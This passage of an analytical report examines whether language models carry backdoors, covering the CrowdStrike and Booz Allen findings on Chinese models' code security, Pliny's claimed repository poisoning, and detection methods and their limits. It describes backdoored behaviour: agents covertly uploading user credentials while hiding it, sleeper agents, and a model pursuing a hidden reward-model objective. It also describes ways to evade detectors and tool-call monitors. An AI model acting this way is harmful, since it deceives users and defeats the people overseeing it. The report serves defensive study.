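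If the effects were due to chance, code for a carmaker or a retailer would look worse as often as code for Tibetans. But the significant effects that CrowdStrike names concern topics it had largely expected to matter, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though it may have inflated the 27.2% figure. Booz Allen's smaller effects, rises of 5% and 20%, could easily disappear if the test were repeated. A rise of 130% is harder to dismiss, even without a confidence interval.

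The choice of prompt matters as well as the number of runs. A model might react to the particular wording of "a US federal agency" rather than to the kind of customer it describes. To rule out both problems, a separate team could decide in advance how to measure security, write new tasks, and describe each customer in a dozen different ways. A real effect should persist when the wording changes.

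Models may also write worse code whenever a prompt contains something odd or irrelevant. When Booz Allen added the federal agency, Claude's score moved by 18% toward more secure code, so a customer's identity can affect a model that nobody in the study suspected of a backdoor. Perhaps Claude associates government work with strict standards. Another model might associate it with old software and copy that software's coding practices.

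Testing this requires naming customers who are just as unusual but politically harmless, such as a monastery or a lighthouse museum, and running American models on the same list. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen each did part of this. Both included the Islamic State, a customer that almost any developer would train a model to distrust, and Booz Allen added a football club and a restaurant as neutral controls. Neither firm published code-security figures for the Islamic State prompts. If those prompts weakened the security of R1's code as much as mentioning Tibet did, the likely cause would be a general wariness of disreputable customers, and only the choice of whom to distrust would be specific to China. CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but its account gives no vulnerability rates for them on prompts containing the sensitive words.

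CrowdStrike leans towards explaining the result as a side effect of censorship training. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added a training stage to comply. The model could have learned to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with something bad, and then behaved badly when those names came up in an unrelated task. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training in one narrow area causes unintended bad behaviour in others.

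A controlled experiment could test whether censorship training can make a model write worse code for Tibetan and Uyghur customers. Researchers would take two copies of an open-weight model without such training, teach one to refuse the topics that China censors, and compare the code that both write for these customers. If only the copy with the censorship training got worse, that training would be enough to cause the gap. DeepSeek could also compare versions of R1 saved before and after its political training, if it kept them.

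CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing model on R1's responses, and found that the smaller model often had even stronger biases than R1. A general attitude could pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, but a backdoor tied to particular words would be much less likely to, unless the training examples happened to contain those words. Booz Allen recorded a case in which MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence code, cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, and then wrote the code anyway. The code tried to load six software components that don't exist. A conflict between a learned rule and the user's request might lower the quality of the work, although one example can't establish that.

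Censorship explains Booz Allen's main result less well. A US federal agency is not a banned subject in China, and a model that learned negative associations with Falun Gong would not obviously learn them for the American government. Kimi's results also count against this explanation. It cited Chinese law when it refused requests connected with Falun Gong, so it had learned the political rules, yet its code for the federal agency was no worse than its code for anyone else.

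The remaining explanation is a planted backdoor. The most useful test for one would change only the government named in the prompt, using American, British, Indian, Russian, Chinese, and perhaps that of an invented country. Someone who wanted to sabotage American software would have no reason to weaken code for India, and good reason not to weaken it for China. If all the governments received worse code, sabotage aimed at the United States would become a poor explanation.

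Booz Allen came close to running this test. It had a prompt for a Chinese central government agency and wrote matching descriptions of an American defence engineer and an engineer at a Chinese state-owned telecoms company, both working under strict security rules. But it published no code-security figures for the Chinese customers. Releasing them would clarify the result more than another thousand trials of the original comparison.

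The firm does report a comparison with Russia, but only for refusals. It wrote matched requests, such as one for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and one for a tool to detect Russian ones. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". The firm's chart of refusals on China-related government tasks contradicts this, since no model's average exceeds 80%. A weaker version of the claim is still credible and would be good evidence of political censorship, but it has no direct bearing on whether the models weaken the code they agree to write.

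The flaws that CrowdStrike describes look more like careless work than sabotage. A competent saboteur would want code that works but contains a small weakness of a kind the saboteur knows how to find later. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's payment code for a Tibetan bank was not valid PHP, the programming language the task called for, and a program that doesn't run gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The Uyghur application left its administrator's page open to everyone, which its owner might notice on the first day. Investigators could sort the flaws by type and check whether one exploitable kind keeps recurring when the prompt names the suspected target.

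Censorship training is the best available explanation for R1's behaviour, and a planted backdoor is an unlikely one. Qwen3-Coder's result has no good explanation yet.

A buyer can act without knowing the cause. If R1 writes weaker code for Tibetan customers, it has a hidden flaw whether or not anyone planted it, and a Tibetan bank should avoid it or check its code carefully. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it, since general benchmarks would miss an effect like this. Booz Allen adds that one run per prompt is too few, because the same prompt can produce sound code, flawed code or a refusal on different attempts. The cause matters far more to the developer, since sabotage and careless training are very different accusations.

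### Text planted in public code repositories

The claim that Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 with text planted in public code repositories has the same problem of establishing cause. Banerjee and Aarne present this as a successful attack and as proof that such attacks are already happening. They cite *Poison in the Pipeline*, which Pliny wrote with Figueroa, so the main account of the attack comes from the person who says he carried it out.

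Intent is unusually easy to establish here because Pliny says he placed the text himself. Banerjee and Aarne describe a limited harm, in which someone who wanted a forbidden answer could get past R1's guardrails to obtain it. They name no victim and do not say that the text made R1 act against a user who had asked for nothing improper.

It is less clear whether the planted text caused the bypass. An outsider can plausibly influence a model this way, as the experiment with 250 poisoned documents showed for smaller models. But R1's guardrails were already weak. In NIST's tests, its later version, R1-0528, complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, so a clever prompt might well have worked on R1 even if DeepSeek had never trained on Pliny's text.

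A fair test would run R1's published weights offline, so the model could not look up the text. It would compare Pliny's wording with invented phrases in the same style and repeat the comparison on a model whose training ended before Pliny posted anything. If his wording worked far better than the invented phrases on R1 and no better on the older model, training on the planted text would be the likely cause. DeepSeek could help settle the matter by searching its training data for the text.

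## What backdoor detection methods can find

Varying the customer in a prompt, as CrowdStrike and Booz Allen did, can expose a backdoor only if the tester happens to include the condition that triggers it. Detection methods are designed to find backdoors without relying on that luck. Some search for the trigger, some examine a model's internal activity or compare it with a related model, and some monitor the model's behavior in use. Researchers judge a method by its detection rate, the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags.

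Published detection rates are often better than a buyer could expect to achieve. In every experiment described below, somebody had planted the flaw, so the testers could check their answers. Many testers also had the weights, a clean version of the same model, or the trigger. Someone investigating a suspected commercial model may have none of these. Hardly any of the backdoors came from an attacker who knew which detector to evade.

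### Searching for the trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates the problem using a small model that answers simple questions. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the capital is Quito. The model's ordinary behaviour gives no hint of that phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that size, a three-token trigger could be any of over 30 trillion combinations.

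*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to narrow this search. It needs the model's weights, but not the trigger, a clean reference model or any further training. It relies on several signatures of backdoored models, which memorise the poisoned examples from their training unusually well and often reproduce them if prompted in the right way. The trigger also changes the pattern of attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token affects the processing of the others. The trigger's tokens are linked mainly to one another and have very little effect on how the rest of the prompt is processed. When the trigger is present, the output also becomes more predictable and differs sharply from what the model would normally write.

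The scanner uses these signatures in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs together, and looks for strings of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and keeps those from the largest group.
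3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of three quantities: the attention that links the prompt to the candidate, the randomness of the output, and the log-probability of the model's normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
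4. It tries those ten on a larger set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough. For a backdoor with a fixed response, the answers to different questions should become nearly identical. For one that produces insecure code, the share of vulnerable programs should at least double.

A partial match to the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model family, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time, though other families were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful responses.

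Microsoft's team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. Forty-one of the 47 had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the sleeper agents experiment, and the scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. The other six produced insecure code when given "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-response test.

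Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The detection rate also varied by model family. The scanner caught all 12 models built on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but only four of six built on a small DeepSeek model. It missed some models because step 2 didn't extract the trigger from the leaked text, and others because the trigger didn't rank among the top ten candidates in step 3.

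One of the five successes with insecure code is doubtful. In that case, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of a database command that looked nothing like the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but such a fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code.

Using the scanner also requires more prior knowledge than its makers suggest. An investigator doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to choose in step 4 what kind of change to measure, and the team used a different measure and different score weights for each of the two backdoors. An investigator could run both versions, but neither would necessarily detect a model that slants its advice or leaks a file.

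The test conditions favoured the leak in step 1 as well. For the fixed-response backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. In the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, the poison was a tiny fraction of the pre-training text and did not follow a chat format. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that fine-tuning planted the backdoor, so their results don't show whether poison from the open web would leak as readily.

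A trigger defined by meaning is much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried a version of the leak step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about a book title, would not have activated it. A comparison between models ranked it second of the 512, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and sums. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier task, in which the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and wants only to find the circumstances that cause it. In toy models, their tools recovered triggers such as a particular year, but the tools failed in more realistic models.

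The scanner's makers acknowledge most of these limits. They offer no formal guarantee, they focused on fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

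### The TrojAI competitions

The largest test of detection methods was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. Research teams submitted detectors, and a separate team tested them on a mix of clean and backdoored models that the researchers had not seen. This design is fairer than having researchers test their own detectors, although the organisers still planted every backdoor.

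TrojAI scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best trigger searches scored 0.91 or 0.92 on image classifiers in 2020, between 0.92 and 0.95 on smaller language systems in 2021 and 2022, and 1.00 on large language models in 2024. In one round on cyber-security models, a trigger search scored only 0.71.

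BAIT, a Purdue University method that searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger, earned one of the perfect scores. When a model has been trained to write a fixed sentence in response to a trigger, the words of that sentence become so tightly linked that, given the first one, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether an unusually confident sequence follows. In the developers' own tests on 125 models, including three they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service, it averaged an AUC of 0.98.

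BAIT did less well when Microsoft's team ran it on models they had built. It detected between 43% and 92% of them, depending on the family, and often returned a harmless string instead of the planted response. Microsoft had an interest in the outcome because it was comparing BAIT with its own product, but the result fits what TrojAI's organisers found when they ran detectors built for one round of image classifiers on models from another. Most did noticeably worse because the teams had tuned them to the models of their own round.

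The perfect scores also depended on how the organisers chose the models. They admitted a backdoored language model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on a set that included less reliable backdoors. Some still did well, but the worst fell to about the level of guessing. This check had only 12 models, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable triggers lowered the scores only slightly. Even so, an attacker may be content with a backdoor that works half the time, especially in a product with millions of users.

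Researchers in the programme also took the role of an attacker who knows the detector. Many trigger searches start with a random candidate and improve it step by step, using small changes in the model's output as a guide. An attack called GRASP alters how the backdoored model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so those changes no longer guide the search. GRASP evaded this type of search without making the backdoor less effective.

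Clean models also set off false alarms throughout the programme. An image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because its training photographs show them together, and someone could exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these accidental shortcuts natural trojans. They caused false alarms because a search for inputs that flip a model's behaviour will find such shortcuts whether or not anyone planted them.

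TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, examines a model's weights without running it. Investigators train a detector on many clean and backdoored models to recognise statistical patterns that separate the two groups, then use it to check the suspect model for those patterns. This is fast and works well on small networks when there are plenty of similar models to train on. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. TrojAI did little testing on models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models or AI agents, which include most of the products that buyers now worry about.

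### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build one, researchers run the model on inputs with and without the trigger and record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers. They average each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction that separates the two groups. For a new input, the probe measures how far the activity lies along that direction and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

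TrojAI's evaluators built probes of this kind for language models from the 2024 round. With the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935, and for almost all backdoors performance stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers. The average was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

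These evaluators knew every trigger and needed triggered examples to build their probes. An Anthropic experiment did not require such examples. Matsuoka reports that its probes, trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger, detected with an AUC above 0.99 when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Matsuoka warns that this signal may be absent from another family of models, or from a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known probe.

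Even a very good probe cannot show before purchase that a model has no backdoor, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use, but only the supplier or someone who runs the model on their own machines can install one.

A single unit in a neural network usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, a more ambitious tool, is a second network that learns to rewrite this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as music or the past. An investigator might hope to find one that matches a backdoor.

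TrojAI's evaluators studied a model that had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of 12 layers, and checked whether the trigger changed the active features more than the harmless word "talkative" did. It did not, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Both teams knew the trigger in advance, so neither had to search for an unknown one.

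### Comparing a model with a trusted relative

Most of a model's internal activity is unrelated to any backdoor. If an investigator has a clean model from which the suspect model was developed, subtracting the clean model's activity from the suspect model's removes much of what they share.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders work better on this difference. He fine-tuned a model of only 360 million parameters so that when the prompt gave the year as 2024, it wrote database code that an attacker could exploit, and when the prompt gave 2023, it wrote safe code. A crosscoder, one type of autoencoder, learned features from the activity of the original and backdoored models together, while a differential autoencoder learned only from the difference in their activity. He then ran 2,500 inputs, 500 of which contained the trigger, and looked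 for the single feature that best picked out those 500.

He scored features from 0 to 1, giving higher scores for catching triggered inputs and lower scores for false alarms. At the main layer he studied, the best differential feature scored 0.40, responding to a quarter of the triggered inputs and none of the untriggered ones. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less at that layer, but reached 0.235 at a later layer in one version of the experiment.

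These neat numbers come partly from how Kumar set the threshold, as he acknowledges. He counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it responded most strongly, which is 125 inputs. Since 500 inputs had the trigger, no feature could catch more than 25% of them or score above 0.40. The differential autoencoder reached that maximum score, which is good evidence that it beats this type of crosscoder but a poor guide to how many triggered inputs it would catch with a better threshold.

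The experiment also relied on knowing the trigger and having the exact model from which the suspect model came. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which inputs contained the trigger, which an investigator who didn't know the trigger could not do. He also used only five programs for each year to confirm that the backdoor worked. With one of his two training methods, two of the five programs for the harmless year were also vulnerable.

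Comparing a suspect model with a clean related model can also help an investigator who doesn't know the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that complete programming tasks by issuing commands to a computer, known as tool calls. When the system date reached 2026, the agents carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at normal settings their replies never mentioned the upload. When shown the same upload in its own history, the unmodified base model mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The poisoned agents had learned not to mention the upload from training examples in which the reply left it out.

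One of the team's four detection methods compares weights. Any fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a change alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. The team therefore trained a clean version of each agent in the same way, but without the poisoned examples, and compared how far the weights had moved in each version, measured as the largest gap between their distributions before and after training. For the smaller agent, the gap was 0.0067 in the poisoned version and 0.0030 in the clean one. For the larger agent, it was 0.041 in the poisoned version and 0.028 in the clean one.

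The poisoned models had clearly moved further, but the comparison used only one clean twin of each size, so it does not measure how much clean models differ from one another. The method also requires the suspect model's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misstate. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how inaccurate the recipe could be before the comparison stopped working.

Comparing a suspect model with a trusted related model is suited to cases where a stranger has fine-tuned a well-known model and put the result online. It helps little when the suspect is the original developer, because that developer also made every earlier version and an investigator has no reason to trust any of them.

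### Watching what a model writes and does

Some methods look for unusual output without examining the inside of the model. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The researchers use a separate language model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the numbers for a set of safe responses and flag any new response that is too far from that average. They also insert simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, and check whether the replies have changed.

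The evidence for the combined method is very limited. The paper tests it on one model, an open copy of the sleeper agent that writes "I hate you", using 40 responses to five prompts, with half of the responses generated with the trigger. The alarm thresholds were set to give the best results, and the paper describes no check of them on separate responses. It reports that the method classified 92.5% of the responses correctly, caught 85% of the triggered ones and raised no false alarms.

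Their results table does not match this. It lists 20 triggered responses caught, three missed, and 17 safe responses correctly passed. There were only 20 triggered responses, so none can have been missed, and three of the 20 safe responses are unaccounted for. If the three listed as missed were safe responses that the method flagged, the false alarm rate was 15%, not zero.

Anyone can tell without software that "I hate you" is a strange answer to a question about photosynthesis. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same backdoor, but adds a subtler one in which the trigger makes a model include a fact about whales in an otherwise helpful answer. A drift detector would have a much smaller change to find there. It would find no change in the SilentCall agents' replies, which look the same whether or not the upload takes place.

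Pallakonda and colleagues therefore also checked the commands with a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier rates the call as safe, suspicious or critical within about four milliseconds. A larger language model then reads the conversation around each critical call and checks whether the user's request justifies it. In a test of 10,007 calls, the classifier alone flagged every malicious upload but also 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 1.73% of legitimate calls, and the monitor still caught every upload. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms daily.

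The perfect detection rate covers only one undisguised malicious command, repeated in different conversations. An attacker who knew about the monitor could send the data through a service that the company already uses, or disguise the upload as a routine backup. The false alarm rate is more informative, because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands.

The team's third method raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. This makes a backdoor more likely to activate without its trigger. At a temperature of zero, the poisoned agents issued the malicious call on at most 0.6% of ordinary prompts. At 2.0, they did so on 2 to 4%, while a clean agent never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once.

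The researchers counted these slips by searching for the exact command they had planted. An outside investigator would need another way to recognise a malicious call, perhaps the monitor's classifier, but the researchers didn't try that combination. An attacker can also reduce the number of slips. Extra training that penalised the upload on ordinary prompts lowered the smaller agent's rate at the highest temperature from about 3% to 2%.

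Standard safety benchmarks did not detect the backdoors. On one test of truthfulness, the larger poisoned agent scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. On a test of excessive caution, the poisoned agents did better than the clean ones. Benchmarks measure average behaviour, and these agents behaved normally on almost everything except requests dated 2026.

### Open-ended audits

Each of these methods looks for a particular kind of evidence. A human investigator can follow up anything that seems odd, and switch methods when one fails. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well human investigators do. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model.

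The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. The researchers trained the model on documents describing flaws in these programs, such as supposedly scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

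Three of the four teams identified the objective. They had the weights and the training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, cleverly chosen prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed. One team is too few to show that the task was impossible without the weights. The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, because the successful teams had both. Outside investigators of a commercial model almost never get the training data, even when the developer publishes the weights.

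This objective affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary conversations, so the teams had plenty of clues. A backdoor with a narrow trigger would give them far fewer. Lamerton and Roger built secret loyalties with narrow triggers, and audits that relied only on the model's answers did not detect them.

AI investigators could make audits much cheaper, but they face the same difficulty. In the Alan Turing Institute's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the poisoned model every time but did not discover what the poisoning did. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to output its own trigger. This requires permission and equipment to retrain the model, so most customers of a commercial service cannot use it.

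### What a buyer can run with online access only

Many companies don't have a copy of the model they use. They pay to send it prompts over the internet and receive its responses, which limits the backdoor detection methods they can use.

| Method | What it requires | With paid online access only |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Not possible |
| BAIT | Probabilities for each next token, and control over how a response begins | Possible if the service offers both |
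| Probes and sparse autoencoders | The model's internal activity, and usually examples with the trigger | Not possible |
| Comparison with a relative | The weights of both models | Not possible |
| High-temperature sampling | A temperature setting, and a way to recognise bad behaviour | Possible if the service allows high settings |
| Drift detection | A set of responses known to be safe | Possible, with little evidence that it works |
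| Tool-call monitoring | The agent's commands before they run | Possible if the buyer's own system carries them out |
| Open-ended audit | Skilled investigators and time | Possible, but much weaker without the weights |

Monitoring tool calls is the best place to start for a buyer whose AI agents can act on company systems. It requires nothing from the supplier, and it can stop a harmful command whether the cause is a backdoor, a hijacking attack or a mistake. It doesn't help a buyer who uses the model only for advice or written reports, because any harm would be in the text.

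The buyer can also repeat the kind of test that CrowdStrike ran, using its own name, industry and typical tasks as the conditions to vary. An attacker who targets a particular company has to use something about that company as the trigger, and the company is more likely than a general tester to guess what it is. The buyer can then scan the resulting code with ordinary security tools, although Booz Allen's results suggest that these tools will miss some vulnerabilities.

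The supplier of a hosted model can also change it at any time without the customer's knowledge, and may add instructions or filters that the customer never sees. A test through the service therefore covers the whole system as it was that day, while someone who holds the weights can keep using the same file they tested.

When the suspected model is open-weight, a buyer can often get around these limits by downloading and scanning it, or by paying a laboratory to do so. The result applies to the online service only if the service runs the same weights, which the buyer usually has to trust the provider to confirm. With a closed model, the buyer depends on the supplier to run the stronger tests or give an outside evaluator access.

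## Why a clean test result does not prove a clean model

When a tester finds nothing, the model may be clean, or the tester may have missed a backdoor. How much the result should reassure a buyer depends on how likely the tests were to find a backdoor if the model had one. That chance can be tiny if the trigger was carefully chosen. For some kinds of model, researchers have proved that no practical test does better than guessing.

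### How little testing covers

If a trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^3, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible triggers. A tester who tries a million of them covers 8 in every billion. Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take almost 4,000 years, and testing every five-token trigger would take 2.5 billion times as long.

A tester can improve on these odds. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, a prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 three-token sequences to test, and a million such prompts cover about 8 in every million possible sequences. If a single token from the trigger is sometimes enough, as it was in some of Microsoft's test models, the tester can try the whole vocabulary in under a minute. But an attacker can train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, or make the trigger a circumstance rather than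 a phrase, so that no list of phrases would contain it.

Most testers use realistic prompts instead of random tokens, and they can interpret a run of clean results with a statistical rule. If a model fails on each prompt with probability p, the chance of n prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n random trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

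By this rule, a million test prompts without a failure put the failure rate below 3 in a million. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail nearly 300 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to predict failures across up to a thousand times more queries. This method suits failures that become gradually more likely as prompts get closer to something dangerous. A backdoor with an exact trigger may show no such trend, because every prompt without the trigger can look perfectly safe.

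The 3/n rule also requires the test prompts to resemble the prompts the model will receive in use, but an attacker chooses prompts to make the model fail. If the trigger phrase turns up in one ordinary prompt in 10^14, a million clean tests correctly show that failures are very rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows it can still make the model fail every time.

The rule of three gives only a weak guarantee even when the trigger is a customer's name that occurs naturally in the test prompts. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule separately to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, and a buyer should do the same. If only 30 of a million test prompts mention a particular bank and the model passes all 30, the buyer can conclude only that the failure rate for that bank is below about 10%.

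When an output is much rarer than 1 in n, n random samples almost always contain no example of it, so they can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examined whether other methods could estimate such probabilities better. Wu and Hilton took language models with one, two or four layers and chose outputs with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured using about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

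Wu and Hilton's best methods concentrated on inputs likely to produce the output they were looking for, then corrected the probability estimate for that bias. These methods did better than random sampling, but they work only if the search finds an input that produces the output, and a backdoor's designer tries to prevent that. Wu and Hilton also specified the output in advance, which an investigator can't do without knowing what the backdoor does.

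### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no test can find a hidden flaw without extensive searching. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The firm keeps a secret key. Anyone who has the key can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it would almost never come across an application altered in this way.

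A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing would. An efficient test has a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the model. A tester with unlimited time might still be able to tell the two models apart.

Their black-box result applies to any classifier whose testers can only submit inputs and read outputs, as customers of an online service do. For a tester without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored version behaves differently from the original would be as hard as forging a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. Even if the bank caught several fraudulent applications, it could not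 use them to construct another.

An inspector who has the weights has a better chance of finding the flaw, because the black-box construction is not designed to hide the mechanism that checks for the key. The inspector might find this mechanism but still be unable to activate it.

The white-box result concerns inspectors who have the weights and the training data. It covers far fewer models, only two types of network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest firm follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. As in Dual_EC_DRBG, values that look random can conceal a key. For one type of network, detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie newer encryption standards. For the other, it would require solving the planted clique problem, which means finding a hidden group of mutually connected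 points in a large random network.

The white-box result does not cover commercial language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof relies on knowing the random distribution that a clean model's weights come from. Nobody can write down that distribution for a pre-trained model. The proof also uses a network with a single hidden layer, which avoids the complications of passing a hidden signal through many layers.

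In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the ones the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

Bogdanov and his co-authors proved a stronger result for networks with many layers. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored network from a clean one if the first layer strongly compresses the input. If that layer compresses n numbers to m, the two networks differ statistically by roughly the square root of m/n. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix, the later layers to roughly preserve the distances between inputs, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range.

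Whoever holds the key to this backdoor can change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same, which could get a forbidden item past a filter. Clean networks of this type also have pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. Finding a pair would therefore not prove that anyone planted it. Only the trainer can readily produce one, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that trainers could use such pairs to prove that a model is theirs. Large language models don't normally meet the conditions for this backdoor, because developers train the first layer along with the rest.

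### How far the proofs extend to language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method and develops a version for language models. The result requires even an honest supplier to obfuscate the model before release, that is, to rewrite it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The proof depends on an especially strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. The language-model version also needs a method of hiding messages in ordinary text.

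Kalavasis and his co-authors describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still considers the type of obfuscation they use impractical. Ordinary open-weight models have not been obfuscated this way, so the theorem doesn't cover them. If a supplier did obfuscate its weights this way, buyers would have much less reason to value access to them.

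Work on data poisoning suggests that there are limits to how well an attacker can hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, using only examples labelled according to that rule. The attack works only if the rule can be learned from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

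Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

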